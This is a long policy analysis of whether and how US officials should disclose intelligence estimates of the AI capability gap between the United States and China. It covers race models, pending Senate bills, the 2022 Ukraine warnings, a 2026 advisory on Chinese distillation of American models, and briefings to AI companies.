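Several of the race models have a single finish line, where the winner gets everything it wanted. AI companies have so far released a series of systems, and a company that falls behind one month can lead the next, which suggests that the race is not very decisive today. That doesn't necessarily make it safer, because each system that a company tests or releases can cause harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take more risks when the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, since each state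 then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. If a race can also end with one side giving up, Stafford and colleagues expect corner-cutting to be worst around when the laggard is about to drop out.

Finally, in the first two models, safety reduces speed at a fixed rate. But some precautions, such as protecting a finished model from theft, may hardly slow research. A month of safety testing may shorten the lead by less than a month if researchers keep working on the next model in the meantime. A developer with even a small lead can take precautions like these.

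Safety research can also change how much risk people accept. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity of 0.3, rivals always deploy their most powerful technology if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, they hold back. An improvement that cut this chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall.

### What this means for the six-month estimate

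To use the 2013 model, an official has to convert the six-month gap into the model's units. A lead of 1 is as large as the whole cost of moving from no precautions to complete safety. If complete safety would delay the leader by ten months, a six-month gap is a lead of 0.6. If it would take 30 months, the same gap is a lead of only 0.2. With enmity of 0.8 and public knowledge of the gap, the risks of disaster are:

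| Delay from complete safety | 3-month gap | 6-month gap | 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 62.5% | 25% | 0% |
| 30 months | 87.5% | 75% | 50% |

The columns cover the invented estimate's 80% interval, from three to twelve months. If complete safety takes ten months, the risk ranges from zero to more than 60% across that interval, so narrowing the estimate would be very useful. But the official also needs to know how long the precautions would take, and can't learn that from any test of a Chinese model.

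Whether to publish the estimate depends on the same figure. Suppose the leader would accept a 50% risk of disaster if neither side knew the gap. Publishing a six-month gap would then reduce the risk if achieving complete safety takes less than 15 months, and increase the risk if it takes longer. If luck plays a large part in who wins, publishing is less dangerous than this example suggests.

A secret briefing to American decision-makers looks better in the model than publishing. It reduces the risk from 50% to 23% if complete safety takes ten months, and to 41% if it takes 30. But this assumes that the Americans use the extra time for safety, and that Beijing neither knows the gap nor learns of the briefing. Chinese analysts can test released American models just as CAISI tests Chinese ones, so Beijing may already know roughly how large the public gap is. If it also knows the full gap, both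 sides would know it after the briefing, which would move the race from the third row of the earlier table to the fourth. The risk would fall from 50% to 25% with the wide lead and rise from 70% to 75% with the narrow one.

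## Telling governments and legislatures

In the race models, telling the leader in secret was often safer than publishing the gap. Officials who hold a real estimate have more choices than that. They can brief a few people behind closed doors, publish a report with the most sensitive evidence in a classified annex, or declassify a few selected findings. Each would treat the invented estimate of six months differently:

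| Form | What readers receive | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed briefing | The whole estimate, including the two informants' reports | Officials, legislators and staff with clearances |
| Public report with a classified annex | The gap, the interval and the results of tests on released models, with the informants' reports in the annex | Anyone can repeat the tests, but only cleared readers can check the annex |
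| Selective declassification | One finding, for example that the rival is training a much stronger model | Outsiders can check only what other sources also show, and only people who have seen the rest know whether the selection is fair |

Legislators in a closed briefing can question the analysts directly, but they can't show the paper to an outside expert, and many of their staff lack the clearance to help.

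An annex can reach more people. The one accompanying the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) goes to the president and the appropriations committees, and any senator may read it under the committee's rules. But lawmakers who are allowed to read an estimate may still do little to check it, as happened with the Iraq estimate in 2002.

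Selective declassification is easiest to trust when it points to evidence that outsiders can examine. The same Senate report states that China has carried out nuclear tests with an explosive yield, and that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan detected one on 22 June 2020. Seismologists can examine the station's recordings and argue about the cause, but no public instrument records the training of an AI model.

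Legislators can release secrets selectively too. In January 2018 the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee voted to publish a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and the memo appeared on 2 February. The Democrats' reply, which drew on the same classified files, came out three weeks later.

### The case for telling more people

Supporters of wider disclosure argue that it leads to better decisions. Many people outside the intelligence agencies make decisions that depend on how far ahead or behind rivals are in AI. Opponents reply that a closed briefing is enough for anyone who needs the information. That is usually right for an export official, but less so for a legislature, where a bill needs hundreds of votes. A senator who finds secret evidence persuasive can't quote it in a debate or use it to explain a vote to constituents.

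Another argument for disclosure is that outsiders will catch mistakes. This assumes that they know things the agencies don't, that they see the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and that the agencies listen. Outsiders do know a lot about AI, and engineers who use Chinese models every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But if they are given only a figure, such as six months, they have no reasoning to correct.

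Congress may also make it harder for agencies to work with outsiders. Section 604 of the US Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that would set rules for the intelligence agencies, would stop one of the intelligence director's budgets from funding analytic work with think tanks that take money from governments outside the Five Eyes. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The rule would reduce foreign influence on analysts but also exclude some specialists who might spot an error.

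Disclosure can also make officials answer for their mistakes if the truth eventually comes out. It usually does for chip production, at least roughly, because market researchers count shipments, but it may never come out for a rival's secret model. Opponents of disclosure can reply that agencies could get the same benefit by publishing their estimates later. This is a good compromise for AI, since an estimate of the gap loses most of its value to decision-makers within a year. However, the informant behind it may still be working in the laboratory, so the agency would have to remove some of the evidence. The delay would also need to be fairly short, but under the 2009 order on classified information, officials who can't name an earlier date for declassification normally set one ten years ahead.

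### The case for secrecy

A precise estimate can help the rival find and cut off the source behind it, and publishing one regularly increases the risk. If an agency published an estimate of Huawei's output every year and was always within 2% of the truth, Huawei would suspect a leak in its own accounts. The agency could round its figures or publish only what public evidence supports, but readers would then have a less accurate figure than the secret one and wouldn't know how much less accurate it was.

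The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this problem the disclosure dilemma. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), they study governments that have intelligence about someone breaking international rules and want others to act on it, but are afraid to reveal how they got it. Carnegie and Carson's solution is a body that can receive secrets and act on them without revealing them. From the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting the intelligence its members gave it. Carnegie and Carson found that governments then shared more with the agency, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The Cold War had also just ended and inspectors had gained new powers, so better protection of secrets may explain only part of the improvement.

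They also warn that governments that supply intelligence gain influence over the body that receives it, because they choose what it sees. No international body yet does this job for AI. Within one country, a legislature's intelligence committee does something similar, and it too depends on what the agencies choose to send.

A rival can also learn from a published estimate what the other side believes. If a secret Chinese model has cut the gap to three months and Washington publishes an estimate of six, Beijing learns that its secrecy is working. If Washington publishes the correct figure, Beijing knows its secrecy has failed and may look for the leak. This objection is weak for released models, because Chinese analysts can see how CAISI evaluates them. A government may also sometimes want its rival to know that it has found the rival's secret project, for instance to discourage cheating on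 an agreement to slow down.

The remaining worry is that a frightening estimate will make the public demand a race. One precedent is *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated booklet based on declassified intelligence that the Pentagon began publishing in 1981 to win support for more defence spending. Moscow answered the next year with a booklet about American forces, *Whence the Threat to Peace*. Congress approved large increases, but Ronald Reagan had won the presidency promising a military build-up before the first edition appeared.

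For AI, private estimates already circulate, so an official one would add to the pressure only if it were more alarming or more credible. Voters can also draw other conclusions from a narrow gap. After a summer of headlines about China catching up, they gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised closer oversight of AI companies. Many issues affected the election, so it is only weak evidence that news of a close rival doesn't automatically create demand for a race.

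A government that announces that its rival is racing to build powerful AI could convince third countries that their own restraint is pointless. Carnegie and Carson make a similar argument about international rules in an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018). They argue that exposing a violation can weaken the rules, because it may persuade other states that violations are common. The parallel is loose because there are no comparable rules against building powerful AI.

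### The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In November 2021 American officials began telling allies that Russia was preparing to attack Ukraine, and the CIA's director, William Burns, flew to Moscow to say that the American government knew. In early December officials gave the press a document with satellite photographs and an estimate that the plan involved up to 175,000 troops. Over the next two months the American and British governments revealed Russian plots to film a staged Ukrainian attack, using corpses and actors, and to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

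The releases didn't prevent the war. They probably helped allies agree quickly on sanctions and made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine, though nobody can know what would have happened without them. Even after the releases, many French and German officials doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion. When a reporter asked for proof of the video plot, the State Department's spokesman replied that the declassified statement was the proof.

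American officials correctly predicted Russia's attack on Ukraine but overestimated the Russian army. In early February 2022 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress in closed briefings that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Wider disclosure would probably not have corrected this error, because outsiders are unlikely to catch a mistake when they share the agencies' assumptions. Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien concluded in *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (2024) that prominent experts outside government had also overrated Russia's forces and underrated Ukraine's.

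A capability estimate differs from a warning of attack in several ways that affect whether to publish it:

- Events test a warning within weeks. No single event shows whether a gap was six months or nine.
- An attacker can respond to publicity by changing the plan. A Chinese model doesn't become less capable when the CIA describes it.
- Commercial satellites photographed Russia's tanks, so newspapers could check part of the warning themselves. They can do this for released AI models but not for secret ones.
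- The United States could risk losing some sources to influence a few critical weeks. It will need to watch Chinese laboratories for years.
- People who believed the warning had fairly obvious things to do, such as evacuating embassies and preparing sanctions. People who agree on a six-month gap may still want opposite policies.

The 2022 approach therefore suits threat information better than estimates of the gap. It might also suit a prediction that a specific capability will appear by a certain date. If an agency learned that a Chinese laboratory would soon release a free model that can break into hospital networks, a public warning would give hospitals time to repair their systems, and the release would soon show whether the agency was right.

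### What the United States publishes on Chinese AI

The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 gives China's rank in AI but not the size of the gap. American agencies also say that Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that ambition doesn't show how capable China's AI is.

The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, is slightly more specific. It says that progress on language models during 2024 narrowed the gap between Chinese models and the leading American ones, but it doesn't say by how much. The same report puts China's nuclear stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and projects that it will exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. So the Pentagon is willing to publish sensitive figures about Chinese capabilities when it has them in a form that readers understand, but AI has no agreed unit comparable to a warhead. The report's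 information on AI was also about a year old when it was published, which is longer than most estimates of the gap.

The most precise official figures for the gap, eight months and then six, come from CAISI, which does not collect secret intelligence and measured only released Chinese models. None of these publications estimates the full gap.

### The China AI Power Report Act

Since 2000, Congress has required the Pentagon to report on China's military. The China AI Power Report Act, a U.S. Senate bill from August 2026, would require similar reports on AI. The secretaries of commerce and state would write one a year for four years, after consulting the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the White House science office.

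Under the bill, the report would have to state the computing power used to train each important Chinese model and evaluate the model's abilities in hacking, biology and automating AI research. It would also list the computing resources of the five most capable Chinese organisations and estimate what share of China's total computing resources comes from smuggled American chips. Wherever possible, it would compare Chinese figures with those of the United States and its partners, which would give legislators the kind of information about their own side that they lacked before the 1991 Gulf War.

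The secretaries would have to submit the report in unclassified form, with a classified annex if they wanted one. Three things would have to appear in the unclassified part:

1. how many AI chips leading Chinese companies made in the previous year;
2. how many they are likely to make in the coming year, and in which factories;
3. how far Chinese chips, models, chipmaking machines and humanoid robots have spread to other countries.

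The projections could greatly improve accountability. Each new report would give the number of chips China had actually made, which readers could compare with the previous report's projection. Four reports would allow three comparisons. If the secretaries predicted 1.5 million chips and later reported 900,000, legislators could ask what went wrong.

However, the bill makes this requirement subject to the protection of classified information and of sources and methods, so officials could still withhold the figures. A count of chips would also show little about their power, which was one cause of the dispute over Huawei's output. The bill requires each chip's processing power to be reported, but not necessarily in the public part. It does not require ranges, levels of confidence or dissents, so an agency could comply by giving a single number even if there was serious disagreement about it.

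The bill does not itself require publication, but a 2022 law generally requires agencies to submit reports demanded by Congress for posting on a public website, with some exceptions. Any of the committees that receive the report could also publish the unclassified part. Within 90 days of each report, the secretaries would also have to give those committees a classified briefing and an unclassified one. The bill combines two of the forms of disclosure in the table above.

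A yearly schedule suits chips better than AI models. Chip factories take years to build, but China's strongest model can change within days of an assessment, as it did in July 2026. The report also poses a conflict of interest, because it must judge how well American export controls work and the Commerce Department runs them.

### Sections 307, 603 and 709

Three sections of the US Senate intelligence bill deal with how Congress learns what the agencies think. Section 307, on selective declassification, would require the director of national intelligence to notify the intelligence committees and the national archivist immediately after declassifying information about intelligence sources, methods or activities, and to enclose a copy. Agency heads would have to do the same when they declassify something because the public interest outweighs the need for secrecy. The Senate Intelligence Committee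 explains that it has not received timely notice in the past.

Under this rule, Congress couldn't stop a misleading release, because the notice comes afterwards. But members who had read the full estimate could quickly point out that a release was one-sided, as the CIA's public paper on Iraq was in 2002, and press the director to declassify the rest. The section covers the director and the agencies but doesn't mention a president who reveals a secret in a speech.

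Section 603 would turn the analytic standards of Directive 203 into law, so that a future director could add to them but not weaken them. Agencies would have to point out significant disagreements between analysts. Most reports would also need a separate section on their sources, uncertainties and alternative explanations. Reports under 300 words and those for the President's Daily Brief would not need one, so the busiest readers would often not see this information. The standards would apply to reports that intelligence agencies publish. The China AI Power report would come from the Commerce and State Departments, so it would probably not have to meet them.

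Section 709 would require the National Intelligence Council to write an assessment for the president and the intelligence committees at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses an export of AI technology. That technology includes advanced chips, the machines that make them and trained models. The assessment would partly be a capability estimate, because it would have to judge how the export could affect America's lead over China and Russia. The committee says it knows of no formal mechanism that now ensures such an assessment reaches the president and Congress before a major export.

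The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China shows what section 709 might change. President Trump announced the decision in early December 2025, and by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress and the public learned these details only in November, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. If section 709 had been law, and the council had taken a month after the announcement to write its assessment, the first licence could not have been issued before early April, and Congress would have had three months to object.

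An administration could ignore the assessment, which would not be binding. It would go to the intelligence committees, although the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees handle export controls. Taken literally, the section would require an assessment for every licence, including routine ones for close allies, which could overwhelm the council or reduce the work to a formality. Ninety days is half of a six-month gap, so a stronger Chinese model might make part of the analysis out of date before officials issued the licence.

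Section 709 also applies before the United States joins an agreement on AI with a foreign government. It might have delayed the channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to in September 2026, if lawyers counted that as an agreement on AI. Congress would benefit from an independent view of such a deal, but a three-month wait could be dangerous if two governments were trying to calm a crisis.

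### Whether these bills have become law

None of these measures had become law by 4 December 2026. AIP's *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (2026) dates the bill's introduction in the Senate to 7 August, and PolicySoup's *S. 5382 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) shows that it then went to the Foreign Relations Committee. The idea has bipartisan support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version 47 to 0 in January, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*.

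The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the intelligence bill by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* reports that the House Intelligence Committee approved a separate bill in July, with its own AI provisions. The two chambers would have to agree on one text. In its report, the Senate committee also tells the director of national intelligence to give notice of declassifications and to write the export assessments. Such directions don't have the force of law, though agencies often follow them.

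The annual defence bill is the most likely route for these measures. Last year's intelligence act became law as part of US Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). This year the House passed its defence bill by only 216 votes to 212, and Democrats blocked the Senate's version (Gungor and Guldogan, *US House passes defense authorization bill*, July 2026).

By early December, negotiators were close to a final text. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to add three measures that would restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Those measures are separate from the China AI Power Report Act and the intelligence bill, and the final text will show whether leaders have added these two bills as well. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in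 early January will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities.

### Sharing with allies

Allied governments need estimates because Washington asks them to share the costs of its policy. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines and expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, according to Eastland. Before the Dutch government restricts those sales further, it has good reason to ask how far behind China is and how much difference the restrictions would make.

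The Senate Intelligence Committee wants more of what American agencies call intelligence diplomacy, which means sharing intelligence with a foreign government to support a policy that Washington prefers. This can work well, as it did with many allies before the invasion of Ukraine. But an ally that receives an estimate for this purpose should wonder whether Washington would also have shared an estimate that made the policy look unnecessary. And if two governments rely on the same American informant, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

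Allies can avoid some of these problems by testing models themselves. Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024, without China. The British and American institutes have the closest access to leading AI companies. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, Lara Thurnherr (2025) argues that these two should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. Thurnherr weighs the benefits and risks of sharing each kind, from testing standards to the results of tests on unreleased models, and says the right answers will change over time.

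A capability estimate contains all these kinds of information. The institutes could easily share their test methods and their results for Chinese models that anyone can download. Results for unreleased American models would help allies judge the full gap between American and Chinese models, but sharing them could expose a company's secrets, and companies might stop cooperating if the results leaked. Informants' reports about Chinese laboratories should stay in intelligence channels, where anyone passing on a secret normally needs approval from the country that supplied it.

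The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how sharing can work when the model is public. It took a week, and the British government's own testers helped reach the result. Ten members would probably have taken longer to agree. If a Chinese model were closed, the institutes would have nothing to download.

### British, European and Chinese practice

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, publishes reports with asterisks in place of the secrets it has removed, so readers can see roughly where something is missing. The prime minister can require the committee to leave out material that would harm the agencies' work, and has some control over when reports are published. The committee sent its report on Russia to the prime minister in October 2019, and Parliament received it in July 2020. A nine-month delay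 would be longer than most current estimates of the AI gap between rivals.

Denmark's military intelligence service publishes a yearly assessment of foreign threats that defines its terms for probability, so Danish voters can see what "likely" means. The European Union's analysts in Brussels write mainly for officials. The EU has no spy service of its own, so they depend on what member governments choose to send them, which gives well-informed governments the kind of influence that Carnegie and Carson describe.

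China has no comparable public reporting or independent parliamentary oversight. State media and research institutes write "internal reference" reports that only officials may read, and the public sees occasional statements such as the security minister's article about American models. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, that China must recognise its gaps in AI and work harder to close them. The published summary didn't include the size of the gaps.

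Under the China AI Power Report Act, American officials would investigate how the Communist Party keeps itself informed, including whether it makes Chinese developers disclose information or hand over their models. If it does, China's leaders may know more about Chinese companies' unreleased models than American leaders know about American companies' models, because American companies share models with the government voluntarily.

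## Telling AI companies

Unlike presidents and legislators, AI companies build the technology whose progress is being estimated. Anthropic is a good example. In 2026, American agencies said that Chinese developers were copying abilities from its Claude models, and Anthropic had published similar accusations based on its own records. Its competitors OpenAI and Google would attend any government briefing alongside it. Its executives also decide how long to test a model before releasing it, so what they learn about China could change the pace of the AI race.

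Officials therefore have a strong reason to tell Anthropic who is trying to steal from it. It is less clear whether they should also tell it how far behind the Chinese laboratories are.

### The Senate's pilot programme

Section 701 of the US Senate intelligence bill would set up a trial program to share secrets with AI companies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, would have to start it within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would run the program for three years.

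To qualify, a company must develop, deploy or operate AI models or the infrastructure they depend on, and must provide those services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. It must also be "a United States citizen", a term that usually refers to a person rather than a company. These conditions exclude a laboratory that refuses military work, though its models may be just as valuable to a thief.

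The NSA could not exclude a qualifying company for its political views or those of its employees. But a government could get the same result by ending the company's contracts, because a company that lost all its defence and intelligence work would no longer qualify. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company insisted on limits to their military use.

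The NSA also could not choose participants in a way that gave one qualifying company a competitive advantage over another. That may be hard to reconcile with the bill's suggested selection criteria, which include strong security and enough employees with clearances. A large contractor meets these more easily than a start-up, and would then learn about threats that the start-up doesn't know of.

Under the bill, the NSA could brief companies one at a time or in groups. It would have to write procedures for making reports less sensitive, and the bill suggests tear lines, classified annexes and the use of company staff who have both a clearance and a need to know. Suppose an informant in a Chinese laboratory reports that it is trying to obtain an American company's unreleased model through one of the company's suppliers. Below the tear line, the NSA might write:

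> A foreign laboratory is seeking your unreleased model through a supplier. Check which suppliers have had access since August.

The company can act on those two sentences without learning that the informant exists. It could share them only with intelligence agencies and other companies that meet the bill's definition, unless the NSA allowed wider sharing. Whatever the company told the government in return would be exempt from public-records requests.

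The bill had not become law by early December, and negotiators from the two chambers could still rewrite or drop the pilot in section 701.

### Whether a company could use an estimate to set its pace

A capability estimate counts as intelligence under section 701 because the bill uses the definition in the National Security Act of 1947, which includes information about foreign capabilities. But the NSA could share only intelligence "germane to" the exploitation of access to American AI systems for spying, intellectual property theft and other malicious activity. The bill's definition of threat information also covers hostile acts such as theft, sabotage and distillation. An estimate that a rival is six months behind doesn't obviously fit, though an estimate that it gained two months by copying a company's model might.

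Even if the NSA shared such an estimate, the company could use it "solely" to detect, prevent or mitigate malicious foreign activity. It could close accounts or move a model to a better protected data centre, for example, but it could not use the estimate to justify cutting or adding a month of safety tests.

This would be difficult to enforce. An auditor can check who opened a file but can hardly prove why an executive changed a release date. The section also sets no penalty of its own and leaves the rules on audits and compliance to the NSA.

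The Senate Intelligence Committee took a different approach to companies that work in the space between the Earth and the Moon. In its August report, it instructs the director of national intelligence to exchange information with them about China's "plans, capabilities and operations" there. So the committee sometimes wants companies to know how capable a rival is. It doesn't explain in the report why AI companies should get less. Perhaps nobody compared the two passages. Another possible reason is that rushing a powerful AI may endanger everyone, while rushing a Moon lander mainly endangers the company's own mission.

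### Faster clearances and one-time briefings

The committee also thinks that too few people in the industry can receive classified information. It says faster decisions on security clearances, or one-time briefings for leading AI vendors and researchers, would "dramatically enhance" the country's ability to identify and counter foreign threats. It had repeatedly heard that agencies were failing to engage the leading AI firms about foreign spying.

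The committee therefore directs the FBI's counterintelligence division and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates defences against foreign spies, to write a joint strategy for briefing the industry. These briefings would reach more people than section 701, including university and non-profit researchers and companies without government contracts. They would cover almost the same threats, so they wouldn't reveal the size of the gap either.

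Faster clearances would help, since a warning may be useless if it takes months to clear someone to read it. But many leading researchers at American laboratories are foreign citizens, who generally can't hold a clearance. A one-time briefing avoids the wait, but if the evidence later changes, a researcher who was briefed may never learn that the information was wrong.

The choice of recipient also matters for the race. A company's head of security can do a great deal with a warning about theft but usually doesn't decide when to release models. A leading researcher may have less use for the warning but much more influence over the company's pace.

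### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 America's NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a warning to the industry that anyone may read and pass on. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. It lists many of the models involved and urges American companies to improve their defences and share what they find.

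The advisory says that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, that it makes development much faster and cheaper, and that the companies use it to try to bridge the "performance gaps" with American models. Neither its summary nor its account of the six companies estimates the size of the gap or how much wider it would be without distillation.

Officials described the effect of distillation in different ways. The NSA said it lets Chinese models "continually close the technology gap", in text reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. CISA's acting director warned that the campaigns "threaten to close the gap", according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Dallas that because the Chinese distil American models,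 "they can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

These statements can all be true if copying helps a follower approach the leader but not pass it. But if the gap had kept closing, it would have disappeared by now, and most measurements since 2023 have found a gap of several months. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that distillation helps stop the gap from growing. An executive might hurry after hearing only the NSA's version or relax after hearing only Bessent's.

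SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the advisory presents no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed the six companies, though it says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness." The article also notes that the advisory asks competing laboratories to share information but does not specify who would bring them together or what legal protection they would have.

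Some of the details also look wrong. The advisory says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used several American models to train R1 and V3. These include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. It later updated both models, so the agencies may have meant newer versions, or they may have given the wrong dates. The discrepancy doesn't disprove the main accusation, but it shows one advantage of publishing, since anyone who knows the release dates can spot it.

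Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026) reports that none of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment.

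The ministry was right that the practice isn't only Chinese. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. But the advisory acknowledges that distillation can be legitimate. It objects to the six companies doing it on a huge scale and breaking American companies' terms of use.

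The advisory probably suited its purpose, because a closed briefing would have missed cloud providers, small developers and foreign companies that could help. Publication also warned the six companies that American developers were looking for them. It came weeks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, when both governments were trying to arrange talks on AI.

### What companies tell the government

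Companies had been giving officials information for months before the advisory. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). RTTNews' *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked to China* reported that the government's proposed responses included sharing intelligence with American AI companies. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of similar conduct.

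When a company's evidence reappears in a government document, it can look like independent confirmation. SecureWorld notes that the September advisory cites industry disclosures. The agencies may have had plenty of other evidence, but a legislator who treats Anthropic's report and the advisory as two separate findings may count some of the same accounts twice.

Companies also tell the government about their own models. The June 2026 executive order encourages them to give it 30 days' access before a release. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the hacking abilities of Mythos before giving selected organisations access to a preview in April. Agencies can't measure the full gap between American and Chinese AI by watching China alone, and these briefings tell them what American models can do.

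A company has mixed motives when it says its own model is dangerous. It may want help protecting the public, but it is also telling a potential customer that the model is extraordinarily capable. Officials didn't have to rely on Anthropic's word about Mythos, because CAISI tested the preview and found it much better than released models at attacking a browser engine.

### How far to discount company evidence

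Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese laboratory has copied an American model on a large scale. A company with nothing to gain would report this 90% of the time if it had happened, and 10% of the time, by mistake, if it hadn't. Its report should raise the official's estimate to 90%. A company that would gain from the accusation might make it 60% of the time even when it was false. Its report should raise the estimate only to 60%:

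> (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

If officials can inspect a company's records, the company has less reason to exaggerate. If inspection reduces the chance of a false report from 60% to 20%, the same report should raise the estimate to about 82%. Officials should therefore spend less time speculating about a company's motives and more time inspecting its records.

Officials should also discount some claims more than others. A company can count the exchanges that passed through suspicious accounts, and officials can check the count. Deciding who controlled those accounts takes more inference. Estimating the effect on the rival's abilities is harder still, and Just Security notes that outsiders struggle to measure how much a model gains from a distillation campaign. Anthropic's claim that the American lead would otherwise have been twice as long therefore deserves a much bigger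 discount than its count of fraudulent accounts.

An accusation can hurt a rival even if the government does nothing. Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe* describes a report that Chinese regulators were investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot after Anthropic accused them of sending sensitive data through Claude. Z.ai's shares fell by as much as 7.4% and MiniMax's by as much as 6.3%, though the reported investigation concerned neither company. These falls don't show that Anthropic's accusation was false, but they give officials another reason to ask for the evidence behind such claims.

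Evidence is more convincing when it harms the company that supplies it. When Anthropic reports that thousands of fraudulent accounts got through, it also admits a weakness in its defences. Officials can also compare claims from companies with opposing interests. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic wants to restrict those sales, so a fact about Chinese computing power that both accept is probably true, unless both got it from the same consultant.

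### Whether briefings speed up the race

The security case for briefing companies is strong. A company that knows which of its systems a foreign laboratory is targeting can protect those first, and each theft it prevents helps preserve its lead. In principle, the company could use that lead to make time for safety tests.

Executives who learn that a rival is close may test their own models less. Suppose an executive plans four months of tests because public estimates put China nine months behind. A secret briefing then reveals a strong unreleased Chinese model, which cuts the estimated gap to three months. The executive now expects to lose the lead during the tests and may shorten them. If the briefing had raised the estimate from three months to nine, the same executive might have added tests. As with a briefing to officials, the effect depends on what the executive believed before.

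Competition among American companies weakens both effects. A company whose closest American rival is only a month behind has little time for tests, whatever China does. A longer lead over China gives American developers more time only if they all slow down together, which no single executive can arrange. The estimate is therefore more useful to a government that could require the same tests of every company.

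Even without the estimate, executives can learn about rivals' capabilities by reading CAISI's assessments and testing released Chinese models. The government's main advantage is what it knows about unreleased models, which is often the most sensitive and least certain part of the estimate.

Threat information can also reveal how capable a rival is. The September advisory says that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. An executive could infer that Moonshot can turn a new American model's answers into a competing product, perhaps within weeks. The advisory says that distillation shortens development but does not say by how much, and a figure of weeks would affect a company's plans.

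Warning a company about the theft of its models might not make it hurry. If Chinese laboratories can copy a model within weeks of its public release, an executive has a reason to delay the release or limit who can use the model. The company could also start training the model's successor sooner, but outsiders would see only the delay or the limits.

An executive who has been briefed on a rival's AI capabilities can't forget the briefing when setting a release date. Companies that plan to merge face a similar problem, because each needs to study the other's prices but must keep competing until the merger is complete. They often use a "clean team", a small group that sees the sensitive figures and has no part in setting prices. An AI company could likewise limit the intelligence to a few cleared security staff who have no part in decisions about training and releases.

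This would work well for routine warnings, but less well if the security team had to ask the chief executive for an expensive change, such as moving a model to another data centre. The chief executive would want to know why, and even a refusal to explain would suggest that the threat was serious. The clean team would still be useful, because a vague suspicion that a rival is close is a weaker reason to cut tests than a secret estimate that it is three months away.

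### The NSA's requests to slow down

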